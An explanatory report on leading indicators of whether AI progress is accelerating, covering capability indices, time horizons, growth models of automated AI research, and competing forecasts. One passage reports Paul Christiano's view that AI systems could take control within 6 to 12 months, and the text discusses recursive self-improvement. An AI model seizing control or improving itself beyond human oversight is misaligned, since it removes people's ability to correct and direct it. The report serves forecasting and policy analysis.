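# Leading indicators that would distinguish accelerating from decelerating AI progress

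## What counts as faster or slower AI progress

AI progress is the growth in what AI systems can do. Researchers who try to measure it disagree about its pace. Some think it is speeding up, partly because AI systems now help build their successors. Others see a steady trend, and still others expect progress to slow as each gain requires more resources than the last.

Disagreement about whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down is partly about facts and partly about scales. Two people looking at the same models and budgets can both be right when one calls the growth exponential and the other calls it logarithmic, because they are plotting different quantities. This section uses five definitions and one short equation to distinguish those quantities.

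### The basic quantities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while adjusting a model's internal parameters to fit its training data. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers raise it by using more chips, better chips or longer training runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP uses ten thousand times as much compute as a run of 10^21 FLOP.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It improves when better model designs, data or training methods reduce the compute needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of a sixfold fall in required compute each year, with a range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

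Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who uses 5 times the training compute and methods that are 6 times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute. Multiplying the two is valid only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute on a small run as on a large one. Ho and colleagues assume that it does, but say they lacked the data to test this.

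A capability index is a single score per model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). A single benchmark can't show a long trend because it soon saturates, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. The main public index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, where a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these two values are arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful, and GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so it does not force scores to rise in a straight line over time.

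The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure. Its researchers estimate how long experts need for tasks that run from about a second to eight hours, give the same tasks to a model, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The tasks come mostly from software and related fields. The 2025 essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, about five minutes for GPT-4, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

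### Why "exponential" and "logarithmic" can describe the same facts

A simple model ties these quantities together:

C = a + b log10(E)

Here C is a model's index score and E is its effective compute. The constant a only sets the zero of the scale, and b is the number of points the score rises when effective compute grows tenfold. Ho and colleagues use an equation of the same form, in which capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute and a separate term grows as methods improve. Including that term in E gives the equation above.

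Returns look logarithmic when C is plotted against E. If b is 10, each ten-point gain requires a tenfold increase in effective compute, so a twenty-point gain requires a hundredfold increase.

Now plot C against time. Suppose E grows by a constant factor g each year, so that after t years it is E₀ × g^t. The logarithm turns the repeated multiplication into repeated addition:

C = a + b log10(E₀) + (b log10 g) × t

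That is a straight line with a slope of b log10(g) points a year. Returns to inputs keep diminishing, but the pace stays steady because the inputs grow exponentially. Diminishing returns to compute alone are therefore not evidence of a slowdown. In this model, progress slows only if effective compute grows by less than its usual factor each year, or if a tenfold increase in it starts to add fewer points.

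Progress also has a different shape when it is measured by time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score, C, tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well, and they fitted the formula time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58). On their scale, which has a different zero and unit from the public ECI, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula gives time horizons of about 4 minutes and about 3 hours. The gap between the two models is 1.05 units on one scale and a factor of 48 on the other, so the same progress would look modest on a chart of the score and explosive on a chart of minutes.

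The following illustrative example assumes b = 10, training compute that grows 5x a year, and algorithmic efficiency that improves 6x a year. The round value for b is consistent with the slope that Ho and colleagues estimated, which converts to roughly 9 to 11 ECI points per tenfold increase. The last column shows the acceleration factor, the current rate of progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period.

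| Case | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Index points, per year | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting trend | 5x | 6x | 30x | 14.8 | 1.0 |
| Yearly compute factor halves | 2.5x | 6x | 15x | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| Compute stops growing | 1x | 6x | 6x | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| Efficiency progress doubles in speed | 5x | 36x | 180x | 22.6 | 1.5 |
| Compute stops growing, efficiency progress doubles in speed | 1x | 36x | 36x | 15.6 | 1.1 |

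If researchers work twice as fast, they achieve the old sixfold efficiency gain every six months, so efficiency improves 36x a year, not 12x. The index then rises only about 1.5 times as fast, because compute growth supplies nearly half of the starting slope and has not changed. To double the slope of the index with compute still growing 5x a year, efficiency would have to improve 180x a year, which is about 2.9 times the old speed. The claim that AI has doubled the speed of AI progress is therefore considerably stronger than the claim that it has doubled the speed of algorithmic research.

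Halving the yearly compute factor, by contrast, reduces the slope by only a fifth, which is easy to miss in a noisy series. The bottom row shows the risk of reading any index alone. Compute growth has ended and algorithmic progress has doubled in speed, but the index moves almost exactly as before.

### Acceleration needs a scale and a baseline

On an index, acceleration means gaining more points per year than before, and on a time horizon, it means a shorter doubling time. Gaining more minutes per year doesn't by itself show that a time horizon is accelerating, because steady exponential growth also adds more minutes each year. For example, a time horizon that doubles every four months grows from 1 hour to 8 hours in the first year and to 64 hours in the second. It gains 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second, though its doubling time stays the same.

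The two definitions give the same result if a fixed number of index points always doubles the time horizon. Suppose, again for illustration, that the number is 5. The time horizon then doubles every 4.1 months on the starting trend in the table, and every 2.7 months if efficiency progress is twice as fast. Dividing 4.1 by 2.7 gives a speedup factor of 1.5, the same as for the index.

Three estimates from real data all point to acceleration, but they differ on its size. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, an acceleration factor of about 1.9. For METR's time horizon, Epoch AI puts the acceleration at 40%, starting in October 2024. METR's own researchers had earlier identified a possible fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 4, which Ho and colleagues convert to a factor of 1.75. The spread suggests how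 much the result depends on the scale, the data and the date at which the analyst allows the trend to change.

The baseline, the earlier period used for comparison, matters as much as the scale. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic that used the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers models that Anthropic has not released. As The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, though its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Epoch AI's figure is also 1.9, but it measures a different change. METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Most of that period comes after Epoch AI's break, when Epoch AI had already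 found progress to be nearly twice as fast as before.

If both findings hold, the second acceleration comes on top of the first. The combined speedup is not simply the product of the two factors, 3.6, because Epoch AI tracks the best model from any developer, while METR looked at one company using that company's own index. Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

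### A jump, a new rate and a rising rate

A single reading above the old trend has at least three possible explanations. The level may have jumped once, with progress continuing at the old rate afterward. The rate may have risen to a new constant value. Or the rate may be rising continuously, as one would expect if better AI speeds up AI research.

If an index that has gained 15 points a year gains 21 the next year (the numbers are again only illustrative), the increase could reflect a one-time jump of 6 points, a new steady rate of 21 points a year, or a rate that has begun to grow by 40% annually. All three explanations fit the first year's data equally well, so only later data can separate them. By the end of the second year, the total gain since the change is 36 points after a one-time jump, 42 at the new steady rate, and about 50 if the rate keeps rising. The practical differences keep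 growing, because a one-time jump brings every future milestone forward by a few months, while a rising rate brings distant milestones forward by much more than near ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how to test for these shapes. It fits eight curves to each of four capability measures and compares how well each curve predicts results that were not used to fit it. The simplest is a straight line. Another uses separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and for all other models, so that both the level and the slope can differ between the two groups. The most extreme is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The paper uses the logarithm of time horizons, so for that measure a straight line means exponential growth in minutes, and an exponential curve means even faster growth.

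The pair of lines predicted three of the four measures best. Reasoning models had brought both a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as steep. The shape is still uncertain, because several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted any single measure nearly as well. Epoch AI also warns that the label "reasoning" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more compute spent while a model answers. The equation above has no separate term for compute spent while answering, so an analyst who uses it will count that gain as algorithmic efficiency.

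The same ambiguity arose again in 2026 with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that scored well above the company's earlier trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. He thinks Anthropic's newer internal models rule this out, because they continue above the old trend line and raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Data points after the jump are the right kind of evidence for this question, but they don't show whether the rate has settled at a new value or is still climbing, and a year of data from one company is limited evidence for deciding that.

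Many of the statistical tests fit two straight lines that meet at a single date. Epoch AI has acknowledged that real accelerations might be more continuous. If the trend curves gradually, such a test will still return a date and two slopes, and the result will look like a change to a new constant rate.

### Leading indicators, and evidence that separates the views

A leading indicator changes before the outcome of interest, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Data centre construction leads training compute, which leads model capability. Company revenue and employment lag, since businesses must first buy the models and reorganise around them. A useful leading indicator must also have a stable enough link to the later outcome to support a forecast. The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes may not meet this condition, because it can rise a long way while people remain the bottleneck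 on everything else.

Whether a measure is a leading indicator can depend on whether its reader has access to data on unreleased models. An index of public models lags the frontier by as long as developers hold their models back. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. METR's evidence includes all three, but an index of released models would omit them. An index that included internal models would give its readers several months' notice of advances before they appeared in public models.

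Early readings are also noisier. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months of its start, but on simulated data with no acceleration, the same test raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Noise also makes it hard to tell whether progress has crossed a threshold, since no current method can distinguish a speedup of 1.97 times from one of 2. In a document published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR used the private version of that document to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore calls it plausible that the company's mid-July models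 had already crossed its early warning threshold, while agreeing that catastrophic risk from them was low.

How much an observation should change someone's view depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A new model setting a record on a hard benchmark is the standard example of an observation with a ratio near 1. People who expect acceleration, a steady trend or a slowdown all predict such records, though those who expect a slowdown predict longer gaps between them. Even a remarkable record should therefore change their views little.

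The predictions in the illustrative table show the difference in numbers. Suppose the index gains 15 points in a year, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. The predicted gain was 14.8 points under the starting trend and 22.6 under doubled efficiency progress, so the observed gain is about 6 times as probable under the starting trend. Someone who began at even odds between the two should now put about 86% on the starting trend. If the yearly compute factor halves, the predicted gain is 11.8 points. The ratio in favor of the starting trend is then only about 1.4, which moves even odds to 58%. The same reading is therefore strong evidence against a large acceleration but very weak evidence against a moderate slowdown in compute, which is better measured by counting chips.

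## Three views of where AI progress is heading

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires hypotheses specific enough to predict what an indicator will show. The three hypotheses in the debate about AI progress are that it is accelerating, that it is slowing, and that it is holding steady because AI's help only offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems.

Most people who hold these views accept that AI already helps researchers and that ideas get harder to find as a field matures. They disagree about which effect is larger, and a short equation makes that disagreement precise.

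### The growth equation

Let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how much a developer's methods can get out of a fixed amount of hardware, and let R stand for research effort per year. Economists who study innovation often relate the two like this:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up research. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. If it is lower, twice the effort gives less than that, because some of the added researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate from the same effort.

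The returns to research, r, equal λ divided by β. r is the number of times A doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, tripling cumulative effort makes software nine times as efficient.

As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring and budgets. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so R grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

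growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

When r is above 1, λ is larger than β and the growth rate rises as A rises, whereas the growth rate falls when r is below 1. Both cases have diminishing returns, since β is positive in each.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the two outcomes with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after it 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, it takes a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Without physical limits, software efficiency would become infinite after eight months.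 Those limits would stop the growth sooner, but nobody knows when. r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and about 1.7 in the explosion.

Automation can also temporarily speed up progress when r is below 1, because it suddenly increases research effort by a large factor. Forethought guesses that full automation might shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software efficiency therefore improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which equals a year's growth in effective compute on the earlier illustrative trend, but without new chips. In the second year, the same formula gives only about two more doublings.

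If r is 3, the doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The first doubling is the same in both cases, so r can't be inferred from a sudden jump in speed. A rising speed is also ambiguous while automation is still spreading, because AI takes over more of the work each month and R can grow faster than A for a time. Only the sequence of doublings after that transition would show whether the process is self-reinforcing.

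### The accelerating view

The case for acceleration begins with the amount of labour that automation would add. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that a company with enough chips to train such a model could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and many millions within a few years. Only a small share of the world's AI researchers work on the most capable systems, so even a fraction of those copies could outnumber the researchers who do.

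This count holds only if a copy thinks as productively as a person. The first systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case ten million copies would equal only a few thousand experts. Forethought expects the computation required to fall soon afterwards as efficiency improves.

Extra labour leads to lasting acceleration only if r is high enough. Forethought collected estimates from several fields, most of them made by Epoch AI:

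| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate for image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant of these, ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is the roughest. It comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. Forethought then raises its estimate of r to about 1 to 4, because better training methods combine with better prompting, tools and fine-tuning, and because some improvements add new abilities instead of saving compute.

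The historical data come from a period when researchers also gained computing power every year. Counting only people as the input credits them with discoveries that the extra chips may have made possible. Forethought therefore cuts its estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2, it takes about 70% as long. This range includes both a quick fizzle and an explosion, and Forethought concludes that an explosion is reasonably likely but far from certain.

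Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, adds an argument from mathematics, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* AI systems have improved fastest where a computer can check the answers and the system can practise thousands of times. Patel thinks that AI research has the same properties, and that it also rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He estimates that an automated researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops would do about fifty times as much work in a week. The argument's weak point is checking, because a proof checker can verify a proof with little computation, but testing a new training method may require a large training run.

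Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that AI is already speeding up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. His account carries weight because he sees unreleased models, but his company also has a stake in how powerful its products appear. METR later assessed Anthropic and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the company's speedup, which supports the direction of his claim.

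The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats that assessment as evidence that the feedback is running ahead of its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI research automates itself within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario if METR's numbers are correct.

If this view is right, new benchmarks should saturate sooner after their release, and a capability index should gain more points each year. Capability should grow faster than added compute alone can explain. Algorithmic efficiency should improve by a larger factor each year. The speedup should appear in the output of whole laboratories, not just in how fast individuals code, and it should keep increasing. Someone who also believes that r exceeds 1 must expect each doubling of efficiency to keep taking less time than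 the last after automation is complete, even if the stock of chips stays the same.

### The steady view

A laboratory needs more research effort every year to keep progressing at the same rate. Suppose that efficiency improves sixfold a year and r is 2. Research effort must then grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year to sustain that rate, because 2.4 squared is about 6. If hiring and new chips raise it by a factor of only 1.6, AI tools must make the whole effort about 1.5 times as productive each year as the year before. Under these illustrative numbers, AI assistance could keep growing rapidly without speeding up progress, because it would only make up for the shortfall in hiring and chips.

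In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI is already improving itself in a limited sense. He distinguishes productivity gains for human researchers, increasing degrees of autonomy that still face diminishing returns, and a runaway loop to superintelligence. He sees progress on productivity and on powerful models that train smaller ones, and he expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually. He doubts that it would become a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

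The growth equation can accommodate a weak loop of this kind. Suppose that research effort rises with A raised to a power φ (phi), which is below 1 as long as people or chips hold up part of the work, while hiring and chip purchases also make effort grow at a constant rate. The loop then runs away only if φ × r is at least 1. If the product is smaller, efficiency growth settles at a constant rate, which is higher than it would be without feedback by this factor:

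1 / (1 − φr)

With r at 2 and φ at 0.25, progress in efficiency becomes twice as fast and then stays at that rate. A large acceleration can therefore end in a new steady trend.

If Naam's measure of loop strength corresponds to φr, he estimates φr at 0.1 to 0.2, and feedback would speed up efficiency progress by only 11% to 25%. Such a small effect is hard to reconcile with METR's guess that AI has caused most of a doubling at Anthropic. However, the two analyses use different data, and Naam relies mainly on OpenAI's.

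OpenAI recorded how often its models completed internal research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was also about 15 minutes, and the July 2026 figure was close to the average for the first seven months of the year. Naam contrasts this with METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% success rate on coding tasks that take people three hours. He concedes that the tasks differ. The comparison is good evidence that benchmark results overstate autonomy in real research, but weaker evidence about speed, because a tool that needs frequent correction can still save its user a lot of time.

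In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to METR's 16-hour time horizon for Mythos by arguing that the model was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, which covers a broader range of abilities. He also considers the 50% success rate used for that time horizon a low bar. He attributes much of the recent gain to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code, and less to larger models. Better tools count as software progress in the growth equation, so giving them more of the credit does not change the pace of progress.

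His comparison with the trend has held up less well, because it used public scores available in May, whereas METR's later estimate for Anthropic also draws on unreleased models. Both readings can still be correct, since progress across all public models may look steady while one company's internal models improve faster.

Once AI did all the research, steady growth would require r to be almost exactly 1. Forethought considers such growth implausible unless governments or companies deliberately held progress to a target. The steady view is therefore most credible for the years when people still do an essential part of the work and investment keeps growing.

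On that forecast, benchmarks saturate about as often as people are used to, and the ECI rises at about its recent rate. Compute and algorithmic efficiency keep growing at their rates of the past few years. Individual researchers report ever larger uplift, but their labs' output rises much less, because the remaining problems are harder and people still have to choose and judge the work.

### The slowing view

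Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027 because scaling is an inefficient way to turn compute into better performance. In an early scaling law for language models, prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Ord's 2025 essay *The Scaling Paradox* contrasts these poor returns with the impressive progress companies have made by scaling. He has since argued that reinforcement learning uses compute even less efficiently.

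Poor returns do not slow progress while inputs keep growing exponentially, and a small drop in prediction error can make a model much more useful. Ord's argument therefore depends on input growth ending. Five more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by 3,125. Even if each dollar bought ten times as much compute by the end, spending would have to rise about 300-fold, so a $1 billion training run would become a $300 billion one. At some point companies will be unable or unwilling to pay, though this arithmetic doesn't determine when.

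In the earlier illustrative table, the index's yearly gain fell by roughly half when compute stopped growing, while algorithmic efficiency still improved sixfold a year. According to the compute-bottleneck argument, the slowdown could be larger, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. If a chip shortage also cut the yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to threefold, the index would rise by only 4.8 points a year, about a third of its starting pace.

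The same argument is also the most serious objection to a software-only explosion. If half of a research project's time goes to waiting for experiments to finish, infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed. In the growth equation, a need for scarce chips lowers φ, the exponent that links research effort to A. If labour and compute contribute equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product, φ is 0.5 when hardware is fixed. The loop then runs away only if r, measured with both inputs growing, is at least 2.

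Forethought takes the objection seriously and offers several replies. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for instance, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could also remove bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early, and shift effort towards prompting and tools, which need little training compute.

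These replies work best if the useful size of an experiment stays fixed. If the discoveries that matter appear only at the largest scale current hardware allows, small experiments that need less compute will miss many of them. Forethought itself raises a version of this problem, which is that past researchers could find easy improvements at each new scale of computing, but fixed hardware would provide no new scales.

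The most capable models take months to train, which is a separate source of delay. A company could use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training. With methods 30 times as efficient, it could cut training time to a third and still train with ten times the effective compute. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. This conclusion depends on each generation of models bringing large enough efficiency gains that some can go toward shortening the next training run.

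Data may run short before compute does. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI systems already generate practice material in mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. In other fields, developers have no easy way to filter out bad examples. Models also need far more examples than people do, and closing that gap will probably take new methods. The bottleneck would still allow rapid progress in fields where answers are easy to check, including much of AI research, but would slow its spread to other work.

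#### The evidence from S-shaped curves

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) argued that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as an exponential. They used the 50% time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. They first fitted a single S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Its inflection point, where the yearly gain in minutes starts to shrink, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had fitted the same kind of curve and found an inflection far in the future.

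Ge and colleagues' more detailed model multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for a model's base ability and one for reasoning. The base-ability curve reaches its inflection point in November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared, and the reasoning curve reaches its inflection point in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. They also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can look roughly exponential until the last one passes its inflection point. On their account, scaling drove the first period of growth and reasoning drove the next, and only another breakthrough of similar size would sustain exponential growth.

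The statistical comparison is weaker than it first appears. The single S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives equal weight to a doubling from two seconds and a doubling from two hours. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve and measured the error in raw minutes, so the few most recent AI models dominate the result. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, that their two-part model has more parameters, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

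Later results contradict the single curve. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The time horizon was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and an estimated three hours for GPT-5 that August, so a curve with its inflection point in June 2025 has a ceiling of at most about six hours. The METR chart that Marcus discussed in May 2026 had already reached sixteen hours.

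The sixteen-hour time horizon also exceeded the two-part model's forecast. A time horizon that doubles every seven months would have grown from GPT-5's three hours to about seven by May 2026, and the two-part forecast was still close to that exponential. A new fit could move the inflection to a later date, but that flexibility is a problem because data from before a plateau provide very little evidence of how high it will be.

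In the theorem's simplified version, the exponential growth rate also drops at every inflection point, so it cannot explain why progress sped up in 2024, as Epoch AI's tests found, unless a new technology arrived with a steeper curve than the ones before it. If so, another such technology could speed progress up again. Ge and colleagues still show that a smooth exponential may depend on a series of separate breakthroughs, and that the next may not come on time.

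#### Limits of current methods and slow adoption

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. His claim is about how far current methods can ultimately go, so it is compatible with years of rising benchmark scores in coding and mathematics. Such scores are therefore weak evidence against it.

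The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on what happens outside the laboratory. They argued in a 2024 essay that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, not which abilities will emerge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations will take decades to absorb AI because safety practices, regulation and work habits change slowly. A capability index could rise quickly without contradicting this second claim, so their position is hard to test with the indicators that the other forecasters use.

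The slowing view predicts longer gaps between record scores and smaller yearly gains on a capability index. On this view, growth in training compute slows first, as budgets, electricity and chip supply limit the largest runs. Algorithmic efficiency then improves more slowly because researchers have fewer chips for experiments. AI tools still save researchers time, but more of each project is spent waiting for results, so laboratories speed up less than the time saved would suggest.

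### Where the views part

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, describes the dispute as being over whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In the equation, this corresponds to whether φr reaches 1. People who agree on the value of r can still disagree about φ, because they differ over how far AI labour can replace scarce experiments and human judgement.

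The slowing view also depends on how long compute can keep growing, which the feedback loop alone doesn't determine because it also depends on finance and industrial capacity. Automation could speed up research just as compute growth began to falter, and an index alone would then show neither change. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises, find that progress has accelerated so far, but that each unit of it has cost more than the last.

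The forecasts are easier to tell apart by their timing than by the labels "accelerating" and "slowing". If progress accelerated in 2026 and fizzled in 2028, the accelerating view would have the better short-term forecast and the slowing view the better long-term one. But the predictions for 2027 conflict, because Ord expects slowing to become noticeable from then on, while the AI Futures Project expects the automation of AI research to be completed that year.

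Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Naam gives most weight to unattended work on real research tasks, while the AI Futures Project relies heavily on METR's estimate of the overall pace. If a laboratory's models failed at long unattended tasks but made every researcher much faster, the first measure would support Naam and the second would support his opponents.

### Revisions since November 2026

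METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in early November 2026, led several forecasters to expect faster progress. Eli Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the world's best human team working without AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timelines, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Lifland as saying that his own median had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

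The speedup surprised even people who had expected fast progress. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4%. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, according to Mowshowitz's earlier post on the assessment. Mowshowitz changed his own view only a little, because he had already believed what the companies said about their internal progress. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that others are now overreacting.

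Amodei has kept his view and asked for stronger measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that "now everything is happening faster" and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors on their own. According to Mowshowitz, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause.

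Naam has held his position, and his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses newer data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between forecasts and real research work is widening. He says the task length at which OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has published less detail than OpenAI. His new evidence therefore doesn't directly test METR's finding, which covers only Anthropic.

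## How fast benchmarks saturate

Some recent benchmarks have saturated quickly, as we would expect if progress were accelerating. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games without instructions, every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026, and by September one had scored 99.9%. But a benchmark's lifetime also depends on how its designers chose the problems and how testers ran the models. Either can change the lifetime as much as doubling the pace of progress would.

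### Why scores follow an S-curve

A benchmark contains problems of varying difficulty. A weak model solves only the few easiest. As models improve, they reach the level at which most of the problems lie, and the score climbs quickly. Then only the hardest problems remain, and it levels off. Ho and colleagues describe this path with a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, both on the scale of a capability index. The steepness k is large if all the problems are about equally hard and small if they range from easy to very hard.

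A model scores 10% when its capability is 2.2/k points below D and 90% when it is 2.2/k points above, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/k index points. On a test where k is 0.15, that is 29 points, or about two years of progress if the frontier gains 15 points a year. On a second test where k is 0.3, it is only one year at the same rate. Someone who knew only the dates could not tell whether the second test had a narrower spread or AI progress had doubled in speed.

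The time before a score reaches 10% can be just as misleading. With k at 0.15, a model that starts at 0.5% must gain about 21 index points to reach 10%, which takes almost a year and a half at the usual pace. The score barely moves during that time, although the models keep improving at that pace.

A test's difficulty is also hard to judge at that stage. Ho and colleagues ranked FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems, among the most difficult benchmarks in their data from late 2025. They suspected that their method exaggerated the difficulty of the newest tests, because almost all the available scores lay on the flat bottom of the curve. A benchmark that seems years out of reach can therefore saturate early even if AI progress has not accelerated.

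### Recent lifetimes

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions in subjects from chemistry to law, came out in early 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best score rose from 13.4% at the exam's release to 44.7%, by Google's Gemini 3.1, about a year later.

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in open-source software and checks each fix with automatic tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a screened version of an older benchmark. Reports of the top score since then conflict. Business Data Solutions' *AI Benchmarks*, a summary of Stanford's yearly AI Index, reports that the best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% within a year. The website Live in the Future lists Claude Opus 4.7 as the leader in April 2026 with 87.6%. The lower figure is easier to check because it belongs to a named model. The summary also gives a score of 71.7% for 2024, which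 does not fit a start of 60% the following year, so it may have mixed versions of the test.

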